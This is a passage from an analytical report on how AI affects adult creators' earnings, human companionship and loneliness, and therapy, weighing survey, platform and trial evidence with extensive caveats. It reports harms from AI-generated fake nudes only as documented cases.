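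| Year to 30 November | Fans' payments | Paid to creators | Creator accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.22 billion | $5.8 billion | 4.63 million | about $1,250 |
| 2025 | $7.84 billion | $6.2 billion | about 5 million | about $1,240 |

Fans' payments grew by nearly 9 per cent in 2025, about as fast as in 2024. The number of creator accounts grew almost as fast, so the average payment per account barely changed and will have fallen after inflation. Growth seems to have continued since. *Canadians spent mind-boggling millions on OnlyFans content this year* (Buia, 2026) reports an estimate by the search tool OnlyFinder that worldwide spending rose by 7.6 per cent over the past year. OnlyFinder uses search and traffic data, which are much weaker evidence than financial accounts.

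These totals rule out a collapse like the one in the essay trade, but not displacement, because spending might have grown faster without AI. They also don't show what a typical performer earns. IBTimes UK's *Erika Eleniak's OnlyFans Success Is Rare* (2026) reports that the best-paid 1 per cent of creators receive roughly a third of all payouts, and that half of creators probably earn less than $180 a year. Many accounts are dormant. Only 2.5 million creators were active in 2025, according to a BBC report reproduced by Hiru News (2026), and dividing the payouts among them gives an average of about $2,500 each.

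These incomes also weaken Danaher's increased supply thesis, which relies partly on the claim that sex work pays comparatively well. The studies behind that claim covered prostitution, where even poorly paid workers earned several times the minimum wage. Opening an OnlyFans account is easier than selling sex in person, but an average income of $1,250 a year would hardly replace the wages from a lost job.

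### Why performers say they earn less

Income surveys reflect performers' experience more directly. *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income*, by the research firm SWR Data, reports an autumn 2025 survey of more than 500 adult creators, mostly in the United States and Britain. In the survey, 45 per cent said their income from adult work had fallen over the past year and 29 per cent said it had risen, compared with 38 and 40 per cent a year earlier. The share earning more than $10,000 a month fell from 19.1 per cent in 2022 to 13.9 per cent in 2025.

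Total payments can grow while many performers' incomes fall. Part of the growth goes to new accounts, and losses were less common among high earners, with 30 per cent of creators making $10,000 or more a month reporting a fall, compared with half of those making up to $5,000.

SWR Data attributes the fall mainly to what it calls the War on Porn, meaning age-verification laws, banking restrictions and censorship on social media. Of the creators whose income had fallen, 98 per cent reported difficulties of this kind, and 54 per cent said fans had trouble reaching their content. SWR Data did not publish the same percentages for creators whose income rose. If nearly all of those creators had the same difficulties, the difficulties would explain little of the fall.

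A comparison between countries is better evidence. British creators reported the largest effect on traffic and sales, followed by Americans and then Canadians. Britain has a nationwide age-verification law, the United States has laws in about half its states, and Canada has none, though many Canadians sell to customers in the other two countries. AI companions and image generators are available in all three, so if AI were the main cause of the losses, it would be unclear why they were larger where the laws cover more of the country.

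Creators who depend on subscriptions, video clips or sexual messaging were more likely than live webcam performers to report that fans couldn't reach them, and the live performers were the least likely to have lost income. Competition from AI would produce the same pattern, since a chatbot can imitate messages more easily than a live performance. SWR Data suggests that traffic from their own regular visitors may have protected webcam sites, and that live performers may simply hear less from fans who have been shut out. The survey analysis does not mention AI as a cause or estimate its share of the losses.

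SWR Data doubts that an oversupply of performers is to blame, because fan accounts on OnlyFans grew by 24 per cent in 2024 and creator accounts by only 13 per cent. But fans' payments grew by only 9 per cent that year, more slowly than creator accounts, and payments per fan account fell by about 12 per cent. Either existing fans spent less or most of the new accounts belonged to people who spent little or nothing. The second explanation is plausible, because only 132 million of the 437 million fan accounts in 2025 were active.

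The Economist, quoted by nss magazine, wrote in January 2026 that online sex work had become more difficult "even where fans want to interact with a human". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a 2026 study of cybercrime forums, covers discussions of "eWhoring", a fraud in which someone poses as a woman to sell sexual pictures or chat. Some forum users think the men they target now turn to chatbots instead. Their view carries some weight because their income depends on judging these customers correctly. But the study also finds that OnlyFans has reduced the supply of targets, so real women have also drawn customers away from the fraudsters.

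### How much could AI performers have taken?

Platforms differ in which AI performers they allow. According to Sacra's *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (2026), OnlyFans requires AI content to resemble the verified human who owns the account. Its rival Fansly banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025. Fanvue then became the only major adult subscription site to accept entirely synthetic performers.

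Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Fanvue's annual recurring revenue rose from $40 million to $100 million in 2025, and Fanvue (2026) announced in July that its revenue was running at $200 million a year. If that figure is the total fans pay, it is less than 3 per cent of what fans spend on OnlyFans. If it is only the site's commission, and Fanvue keeps a fifth of each payment as OnlyFans does, fans are spending about $1 billion a year on Fanvue, or 13 per cent of the OnlyFans total.

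Even the larger figure overstates what synthetic performers have taken, because Fanvue also hosts human performers and some of its customers may never have paid for sexual content before. But the calculation leaves out spending on companion apps and explicit images that people make themselves. Sacra notes that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has a "spicy mode" that produces explicit images on request, with no subscription site involved. If someone uses it instead of paying a performer, that substitution doesn't appear in any platform's sales.

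### Studio pornography

Studio pornography should be easier to replace than webcam work, because the viewer never interacts with the performer. It is also harder to study, because no public series comparable to the earnings reports of OnlyFans' parent tracks studios' earnings or the number of performers they hired before and after AI image generators appeared. SWR Data describes OnlyFans' parent as one of the only adult companies to report its earnings.

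Price is unlikely to drive viewers away from studios, because most already watch for free. AI's advantage is more in production costs. A studio that can make a convincing scene without hiring anyone saves the cost of performers, even if its viewers would prefer real people but can't tell the difference. In 2002, Supreme Court justices made a similar argument about producers of abuse imagery. Performers could therefore lose work even if viewers' preferences stayed the same, and a survey of those preferences would not detect the loss.

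For some people, making AI pornography may be a new activity rather than a replacement for watching pornography. *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* is a study of 390 Reddit posts collected in August 2024. About 60 per cent of the posts discussed how to make the material, and only 13 per cent described using it. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, interviewed 28 people who make AI sexual content, and the title suggests a hobby as much as a cheaper product. But hobbyists are far more likely to post or give interviews than people who only watch, so neither study can show how common the hobby is. The studies also can't show whether hobbyists spend less on human performers.

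### Performers who use AI themselves

Many performers had adopted AI before AI-generated competitors became a serious business. In a summer 2024 survey by SWR Data of more than 400 adult creators, 62 per cent used AI tools in their work, according to *Most adult creators use AI in their work, new data says* (2024). Of those, 80 per cent used them for ideas. Far fewer had used AI to generate content (28 per cent), to chat with fans (18 per cent) or to create a digital twin, an interactive AI version of themselves (8 per cent). Among creators, 36 per cent thought AI was good for them and 37 per cent thought it was bad.

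A fan who pays for messages on a performer's account may be talking to a chatbot, and OnlyFans' financial accounts record that sale the same way as one in which the performer typed every word. AI can therefore displace human work without reducing spending. The people who lose work may not be the performers, because some agencies that manage popular accounts pay other people to write the messages. The study of cybercrime forums notes that these agencies have their own automation strategies, and that some former romance fraudsters now provide them with automation services.

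AI can benefit performers. Answering messages takes hours, and a chatbot can handle the dull or abusive ones. Polyester's *OnlyFans Twins* describes digital twins as a way for creators to keep some control over their image and keep earning from it, though it also raises the question of whether they are just another form of exploitation.

If AI twins like Lily Phillips's take fans from other performers, income should become more concentrated at the top. There is no clear sign of this so far. In SWR Data's surveys, the share of creators earning more than $25,000 a month fell from 6.0 per cent in 2022 to 4.9 per cent in 2025, though a survey of a few hundred creators would include too few of the very highest earners to settle the question.

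### Copied work and copied faces

AI can also harm performers who lose no customers to it. Developers have trained image generators on pornography collected from websites without asking or paying the performers. Other people use AI to put a real performer into scenes she never made. Both are wrong even if total sales of human pornography rise. Neither wrong occurs when a performer licenses a digital twin of herself.

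AlgorithmWatch describes a British sex worker, under the name Laura, who learned that her content might have leaked from sites for paying members. She then found on Google a picture of herself kissing a celebrity she had never kissed. A former girlfriend of Annie, a Polish sex worker, sent Annie's family AI-made nude pictures of her and revealed what Annie did for a living. The pictures also spread online, and they exposed Annie's address because the original photographs showed parts of the house and neighbourhood. Annie had to move and was afraid to work for months.

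Every sex worker interviewed for the investigation had lost income after becoming afraid to advertise in the usual places. The investigation covered only a few people, and its author works for groups that campaign for sex workers, so it can't show how common the problem is. But fear of advertising is another way AI can reduce sales of human sexual services. If adverts and sales fell after nudification tools appeared, a researcher might conclude that customers had switched to AI when sellers had actually withdrawn out of fear.

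Some of the copying replaces purchases directly. Anyone who can make a fake nude of a performer for free has less reason to pay for a real one, and the tool may have been trained on other performers' work. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, estimates that people have downloaded such apps 483 million times from Apple's store alone, and that the apps have earned more than $122 million. Many of these apps are marketed as something else, such as a romantic companion, so an unknown share of the downloads came from people who wanted a different feature.

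Victims have had little help. British police told Laura they could do little because the picture was AI-generated, so nobody could be sure it showed her. Most platforms ask for identifying information before they take a picture down, so a sex worker reporting a fake may have to hand over the legal name she has kept out of her work.

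## What human contact do AI companions displace?

AI companions can displace a lot of human contact without taking customers from sex workers. Someone who spends an hour each evening with a companion gives up an hour of something else, which could be paid chat with a performer, a call to a friend, dinner with a partner, television or sleep. Far more companion users probably have friends than have ever paid for sex, so companions are more likely to take time from friends than from performers. In that case, they would displace contact that is good for people.

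Mark Zuckerberg expects AI to add to people's friendships, which implies that the two are complements. Several trials and panel studies provide evidence on this, and most of those that lasted longer than a few days suggest the opposite.

### What users might otherwise be doing

No study appears to have measured a diversion ratio for companions, which is the share of users' companion time that came from each alternative. Interviews do give some idea of when people use the apps. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, participants kept answering, "When I'm alone." They talked to chatbots late at night, after a work meeting, before a date or when they couldn't sleep. Much of that time would not have gone to other people anyway, although someone alone at eleven at night might have phoned a friend.

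Other evidence suggests that AI companions compete more directly with human contact. In the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) of Harvard Business School cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a conversation about something important. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship.

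Replika's sudden removal of its erotic roleplay feature in early 2023 was a chance to see where users go instead. De Freitas and other researchers compared Reddit posts from before and after the removal and found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. They also asked Replika users how much they would mourn the loss of various things, and only a pet ranked above the companion. These results show how attached users were, but not whether they turned to partners, friends or paid performers.

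### Relief that does not build up

The best evidence in favour of companions comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024). A session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing. This seemed to be mainly because users felt heard. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help them, so people who would benefit may not think of trying one.

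In a week-long experiment, each session with the AI companion brought relief, but the relief did not accumulate across sessions. In the human comparison, participants talked to a stranger, and talking to a friend might have helped more.

Li, Folk and colleagues, in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a supportive chatbot, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students who texted a peer became less lonely. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, those who texted the chatbot ended up as lonely as the journal writers, although their mood improved right after each chat.

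De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which could have given them a head start, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But a fellow student is also someone to have lunch with, who may introduce you to others, and a fair comparison should include this advantage of people over chatbots.

### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, another solitary pastime, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

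The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers relationships and a sense of belonging. But the trial could easily have missed a small effect. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) or more, which would be a large effect for ten minutes a day.

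Early in the trial, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did. After one week, the Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone by the end. If companions worked by satisfying the need for company, the Replika users should have scored lower.

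Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores had not changed any more than other people's. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale did not detect, or they may have liked the chatbot and so judged its effects favorably.

The word games are a good control for the novelty of a daily task, but they can't show what either activity took time away from. If Replika and Wordle reduced time with friends by the same amount, the trial would find no difference.

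### A month of personal conversations

In a much larger trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026, a CESifo working paper). The other half kept to their usual habits, including any AI use. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

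The people who talked with an AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and more of them felt depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, which may explain why someone would keep up a habit that was making them worse off.

The size of the trial makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it also means that the effects could be small. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish, which they calculated would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A change of that size matters if it happens to a billion people, but few individuals would notice it in themselves.

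The dinner result is the most useful for measuring displacement. A gloomy mood could affect someone's answers about loneliness or life satisfaction, but is less likely to change how many dinners they remember eating alone. One conversation a day is unlikely to leave someone without time for dinner with friends. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out. On this account, the conversations reduced people's desire for company more than the time they had for it.

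The chatbot may not be the only cause, because the trial had no group that wrote about personal matters each day without one. Dwelling on one's problems for a month might lower anyone's mood. The participants also had not sought out these conversations. Daily personal conversations with a chatbot could affect a contented person who was assigned them differently from a lonely person who chose them.

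Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, ran another four-week trial with 981 people, measuring loneliness and contact with real people. They varied whether participants used text or voice and what they talked about. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show how any of them compares with using no chatbot.

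### Two weeks without AI

Another way to find out what a product displaces is to take it away from people who use it. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

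Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The estimate is consistent with anything from almost no effect to about 0.19. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person interaction and felt more socially supported. Their general mood and wellbeing did not change detectably.

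Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. For 84 per cent, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. But people also contact each other to ask practical questions. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 7.7 per cent of responses mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. This is direct evidence of substitution between AI and people, though only in a minority of responses, and 42 per cent reported little or no change.

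People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more hours a day did not. If AI displaced human company mainly by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most. The result makes more sense if what matters is the habit of asking ChatGPT first. But participants estimated their own hours, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship.

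The experiment has several weaknesses. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent), although a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable or tried to be. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, which would have excluded the people most attached to their chatbots, who are the most like users of companion apps.

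### Following users for a year

Longer studies have had to rely on people who chose to use companions, so selection is again a problem. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. The influence seemed to run both ways. As Hedrih (2026) reports, lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did tended to be lonelier later.

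By measuring people repeatedly, researchers can see whether companion use or loneliness changed first, but they can't rule out another cause that affects both, such as a divorce.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, including friends and romantic partners. They surveyed 439 of these users again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing.

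Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companions displace human company, but they measured in-person contact only at the second survey. The same pattern would appear if people had lost friends during the year and then talked more to chatbots. The link to wellbeing through human contact is also weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and through that with only about 0.02 less wellbeing.

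More than three-fifths of the original users were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users were less likely to return, so the follow-up data are weakest for the people for whom displacement would be greatest. A statistical correction reduces this problem but can't show what happened to the missing users.

Another finding is more useful for predicting how milder use might develop. Of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship later. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,506 of the most popular posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and similarly found that many members had started by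 using a chatbot for practical tasks and had not been looking for a relationship. Members mostly described benefits, including less loneliness, but people with bad experiences would have less reason to join or stay.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to approximate an experiment. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared what each person posted across the site in the year before and the year after first joining a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar users from three other groups: those in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, those in forums about voice assistants, and those who did not post about AI assistants. Then they subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, the same method Brown and colleagues used for states that lost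 Pornhub.

After joining, Replika users expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in their posts. They also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief. The researchers consider these effects mixed because putting grief into words can be healthy. The comparison groups make it less likely that the results reflect a general change among people interested in AI. But a first post isn't the same as first use, and matching users on past posts can't detect a very recent bereavement or break-up. Replika also removed erotic roleplay during the study period, so some of the distress may come from losing a companion.

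### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory when set out by what the researchers compared and for how long.

| Study | AI use compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | YouTube, journal, a stranger | Single sessions, and daily for a week | Less lonely after each session, with no build-up |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a fellow student, or a journal | Two weeks | Same as the journal, lonelier than with a student |
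| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Three weeks | No detectable difference in loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | Four weeks | Lonelier, more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | Two weeks, then two more | Less lonely without AI, more contact in person |
| Folk and Dunn | Less use of AI for company | Twelve months | Users lonelier later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Less intensive use | Twelve months | Heavier users saw people less |

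An AI companion can make someone feel better in the moment and still leave them lonelier a month later. Loneliness is unpleasant partly because it pushes people to seek company, much as hunger pushes them to eat, so a companion that eases the feeling may also weaken the urge to see people. The Replika trial is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because its users wanted company more than the word-game players did. But the trial did not show whether they saw more people.

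The measured effect of AI companions on loneliness also depends on the comparison. Chatting with one seems no worse than other things people do alone, such as playing word games or writing a journal, but it does worse when compared with a person, or with an ordinary month that includes time with people. Promoters can therefore honestly cite a trial that compared companions with YouTube, and critics one that compared them with a fellow student. The relevant comparison for a particular user is what they would have done without the app.

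For people with very little company, there may be nothing to displace. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Unless the programme had a comparison group, this result can't show that the chatbot was the reason, though a benefit would be most plausible in this population. Crédoc, a French research centre, found that people who use AI for emotional support have a more active social life than average but still feel lonely. These users are not typically isolated, and they may turn to chatbots for something their friends don't provide rather than simply to replace them.

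The type of use explains less than one might expect. Human contact was lower with AI in both experiments, though Zhao's participants mostly wanted help with tasks and Fréget's held personal conversations. Neither trial recruited people who had already chosen a dedicated companion app. The studies of such people are all observational, and an experiment that took the app away from them would raise ethical problems, because Replika users grieved strongly when they lost one feature.

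If companions increase loneliness, they could increase demand for paid sex, because isolation is one of the motives Levy lists for buying it. They could also prevent a purchase on a particular evening by providing some relief. Both effects are speculative, and the trials measured neither. A deactivation experiment that also recorded spending on performers and sex workers would test the substitution claim better than any study so far.

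### What partnered users say

The most detailed survey on whether AI has replaced someone in people's lives is *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), which covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent said they often chatted with an AI that acted like a romantic partner. The figure was 17 per cent among married people and 13 per cent among those who were dating.

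Among the users, 54 per cent said the companions replaced specific human relationships at least sometimes, including about 60 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women. But 68 per cent agreed that the companions enhanced their relationships. Assuming the 54 and 68 per cent figures describe the same users, at least 22 per cent gave both answers. Both could be true of the same person, who might, for example, confide in a chatbot instead of a sister and be more cheerful with a husband as a result.

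These answers can't be converted into a diversion ratio. A "human relationship" could be a friendship, a former partner, an affair or regular chats with a webcam performer, and replacing it "sometimes" could mean one conversation or most of them. All respondents still had partners, so the companion had not completely replaced the relationship with the partner.

The 15 per cent may also be too high. Willoughby and colleagues recruited from an online panel and filled quotas for sex, region and ethnicity, but those quotas do not make the sample representative in other ways. They screened out bots and inattentive respondents, but careless answers that get through push up estimates of uncommon behaviour. A Gallup survey they cite found that 10 per cent of 18- to 28-year-olds, with or without a partner, had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

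Regular users reported less stable relationships and poorer communication with their partners. The researchers write in a summary heading that AI companions "decrease the stability" of real relationships, but they acknowledge elsewhere that their data can't show whether companions make partners unhappy or unhappy partners look for companions. The two institutes behind the survey promote marriage, and their report calls AI relationships "counterfeit", which may explain the heading.

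Users' secrecy is some evidence that they see a conflict. Among frequent users of companions, 30 per cent said their partner knew nothing about it, and 69 per cent of those hiding some of their use thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent. Many also wished their partner behaved more like the AI. The report puts the share at 50 per cent in its summary and 60 per cent in its main text, perhaps because the two figures cover different groups of users.

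Interviews suggest how such a preference might affect single people. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said they felt better, had learned social skills and were more willing to wait for someone who would treat them well. Some also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said they had become less interested in dating people. If this loss of interest is common, much of the displacement will be relationships that never begin, and a survey of people who already have partners will miss it.

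## Do therapy chatbots replace human care or reach people without it?

In the companion trials, a chatbot appeared harmless compared with a word game but worse than a fellow student. The choice of comparison matters even more for therapy chatbots, because the alternative may be an effective treatment. A user's counterfactual is what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone with depression might otherwise have seen a human therapist, received no help, or turned to a worse source of help, such as a forum whose members encourage one another to starve.

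### One chatbot, three situations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human therapist lowers a patient's score on a depression scale, where higher is worse, by 8 points over three months, and a chatbot lowers it by 5. People with no help improve by 2 points because low moods often lift by themselves, while people who rely on a bad forum don't improve at all.

gain from the chatbot = improvement with it − improvement without it

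| What the user would otherwise have had | Improvement without the chatbot | Improvement with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human therapist | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| No help | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| A worse source of help | 0 | 5 | +5 |

The chatbot is the same in every row, but it helps people who would have had no help and harms those who gave up a good therapist for it. If, without the chatbot, 200 of 1,000 users would have seen a therapist, 700 would have had no help and 100 would have used the forum, the total gain is 2,000 points. That is an average of 2 per user, but the 200 who would have seen a therapist are worse off. If nobody would have used the forum, the chatbot would do net harm once more than half of its users had given up a therapist.

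Many people use a chatbot and a therapist together, and the chatbot benefits them only by what it adds to the therapy. Its effect could be negative if it contradicts the therapist. A chatbot may also delay treatment. If it makes a problem bearable for six months, the user may still see a therapist afterward and be counted as a patient in any later survey, despite the six-month delay.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. These estimates don't show whether chatbot users are typical of people who go untreated.

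### How many people use chatbots this way

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 43 per cent of those did so at least monthly. The share who had asked was up from about one in eight in an earlier national survey, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025).

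In an early 2026 poll of 1,343 American adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 16 per cent had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28 per cent among people under 30 and 8 per cent among people aged 50 and over. People in severe distress seem to use it more. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

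Much of this use is not therapy. In the KFF poll, 11 per cent of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, and 9 per cent had talked through personal concerns with it as they would with a companion. Someone who asks a chatbot what a panic attack feels like would otherwise have typed the question into a search engine, so the chatbot neither replaces a therapist nor reaches someone who had nowhere else to ask.

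### Do the users lack care?

KFF found that 30 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults. That suggests chatbots reach people whom the care system misses. But most Americans have insurance, and the overall figure of 16 per cent implies that about three-quarters of the users were insured. Some of those insured users may still have been unable to find a therapist on their plan who was taking new patients.

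McBain and colleagues found that the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice were nearly twice as high among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health as among those who had not. Chatbots and professional care could complement each other, or teenagers who feel terrible could simply have more reason to seek both.

KFF also found that 42 per cent of people who had used AI for their mental health said they later followed up with a mental health professional. Only 234 people answered, so the true figure could be from about a third to a half. The other 58 per cent are roughly 9 per cent of all American adults. Some of them needed no professional and others had no way of getting one, but some may have skipped an appointment they would otherwise have made. The size of this last group determines how much care chatbots displace, but KFF's question doesn't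 separate it from the others.

People's reasons for turning to AI are a rough guide, although KFF asked only about health in general, including physical problems. Wanting a quick answer was a major reason for 65 per cent of users, compared with 19 per cent for being unable to afford a provider and 18 per cent for having no regular provider or appointment. Among users under 30, the group most likely to ask about their mental health, 38 per cent said they had no provider or could not get an appointment, and 29 per cent cited cost.

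Chatbots are more likely to replace human care for people who don't want to pay for it than for people who can't. In a survey of more than 5,500 adults by West Health and Gallup, described in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27 per cent of people who had recently used AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14 per cent said they were unable to. If the same pattern held for mental health, chatbots would replace human care for more people who don't want to pay than they would newly reach among people who can't, though the two groups may overlap.

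### Shame, cost and disappointment with therapists

Some people who could see a therapist don't want to. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied 395 users of Ash, an emotional support chatbot. Users rated on a five-point scale how much they thought Ash could help them, and wrote about why they had avoided therapy or how their therapy had gone. Two coders marked whether each written answer mentioned shame or stigma, trouble getting access, or cost.

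People who wrote about shame rated Ash 0.45 points higher, and people who wrote about access rated it 0.31 points higher. Mentioning cost made no clear difference to ratings, perhaps because Ash was free at the time, but people who mentioned it had 70 per cent more sessions. These effects are modest, with shame accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Of these users, 74 per cent had already seen a mental health professional, which is the most important figure for judging whether Ash replaces human care. Shame was linked to higher ratings only among people with experience of therapy, so Ash did not especially appeal to people who had been too embarrassed to try therapy. Of the 258 users who compared Ash with past therapy, 67 per cent said Ash had helped them more. Several wrote that therapists had been dismissive or had told them what they already knew.

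If those answers are typical, many users of dedicated apps are former patients whose alternative may be another attempt at therapy that they expect to fail, rather than good therapy or no care at all. But the sample leans strongly towards people who like the product. The researchers emailed known users, analysed only the third of respondents who wrote comments, and could not reach people who had deleted the app because they disliked it. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Usage logs show no session for about a fifth of the sample, possibly because some people gave a different email address in the survey.

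People who aren't already chatbot customers rate human therapists more highly than AI. In spring 2025, Park, Brown and colleagues asked 1,155 students at one American university and 651 adults the same questions about AI and human therapists (*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, 2025). The adults were recruited online to match the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Both groups thought therapists were better at emotional support, coping skills and tailoring advice to the person, and were more inclined to use a therapist. They rated AI higher only on price and availability.

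Park and colleagues then found that, in both groups, the belief that therapy was affordable best predicted intending to see a therapist. People who thought AI was cheap were no more likely to intend to use it, but those who thought it could offer emotional support were. Beliefs about one option also predicted interest in the other, as you would expect if the two were substitutes. Students who doubted that therapists were reliable were more open to AI, and people who worried about AI and privacy leaned towards therapists. However, the study measured intentions, not behaviour, and students' doubts about therapists might fade if their doctor recommended a particular one.

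When the researchers asked what roles AI plays in mental health support, 30 per cent of the adults and 10 per cent of the students ticked "therapist substitute". People could tick a role without ever having used AI that way, so these figures don't measure how many had replaced a therapist. The gap may reflect campus counselling, which gives students an alternative that many adults lack.

### What Reddit users wrote

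The claim that users see chatbots as an addition to therapy comes largely from one study of Reddit. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) used language models to search 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health forums and found 5,126 in which people described using AI for emotional support or asked about it. According to Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, for nearly all uses, more people described AI as a complement to human therapists than as better or worse.

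The paper's own totals give a different impression. Three-quarters of the posts did not compare AI with therapy. Of the 1,280 that did, 639 described AI as worse, 478 as complementary and 163 as better. Both statements can be true if the unfavourable posts are concentrated in a few uses, and the paper reports that people seeking reassurance or help in a crisis were especially likely to call AI worse.

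Even the totals don't show whether chatbots replace therapists, because a person can think a chatbot is worse and use it anyway when a therapist costs $200 an hour, while someone who thinks it is better can still use both. The labels are also unreliable. The language model's sorting of these comparisons scored 0.64 for agreement with the researchers' own, where 1 is perfect agreement. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, which draws on interviews, better describes how people combine the two. People often use chatbots alongside therapy, and some use them as a substitute when they can't afford a therapist, can't reach one or don't trust one.

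### What the trials compared

Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression in most trials, but nearly all of these trials compared the chatbot with little or no help. Woebot, an early scripted chatbot, taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that college students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who got only information, but the two groups did not differ in anxiety.

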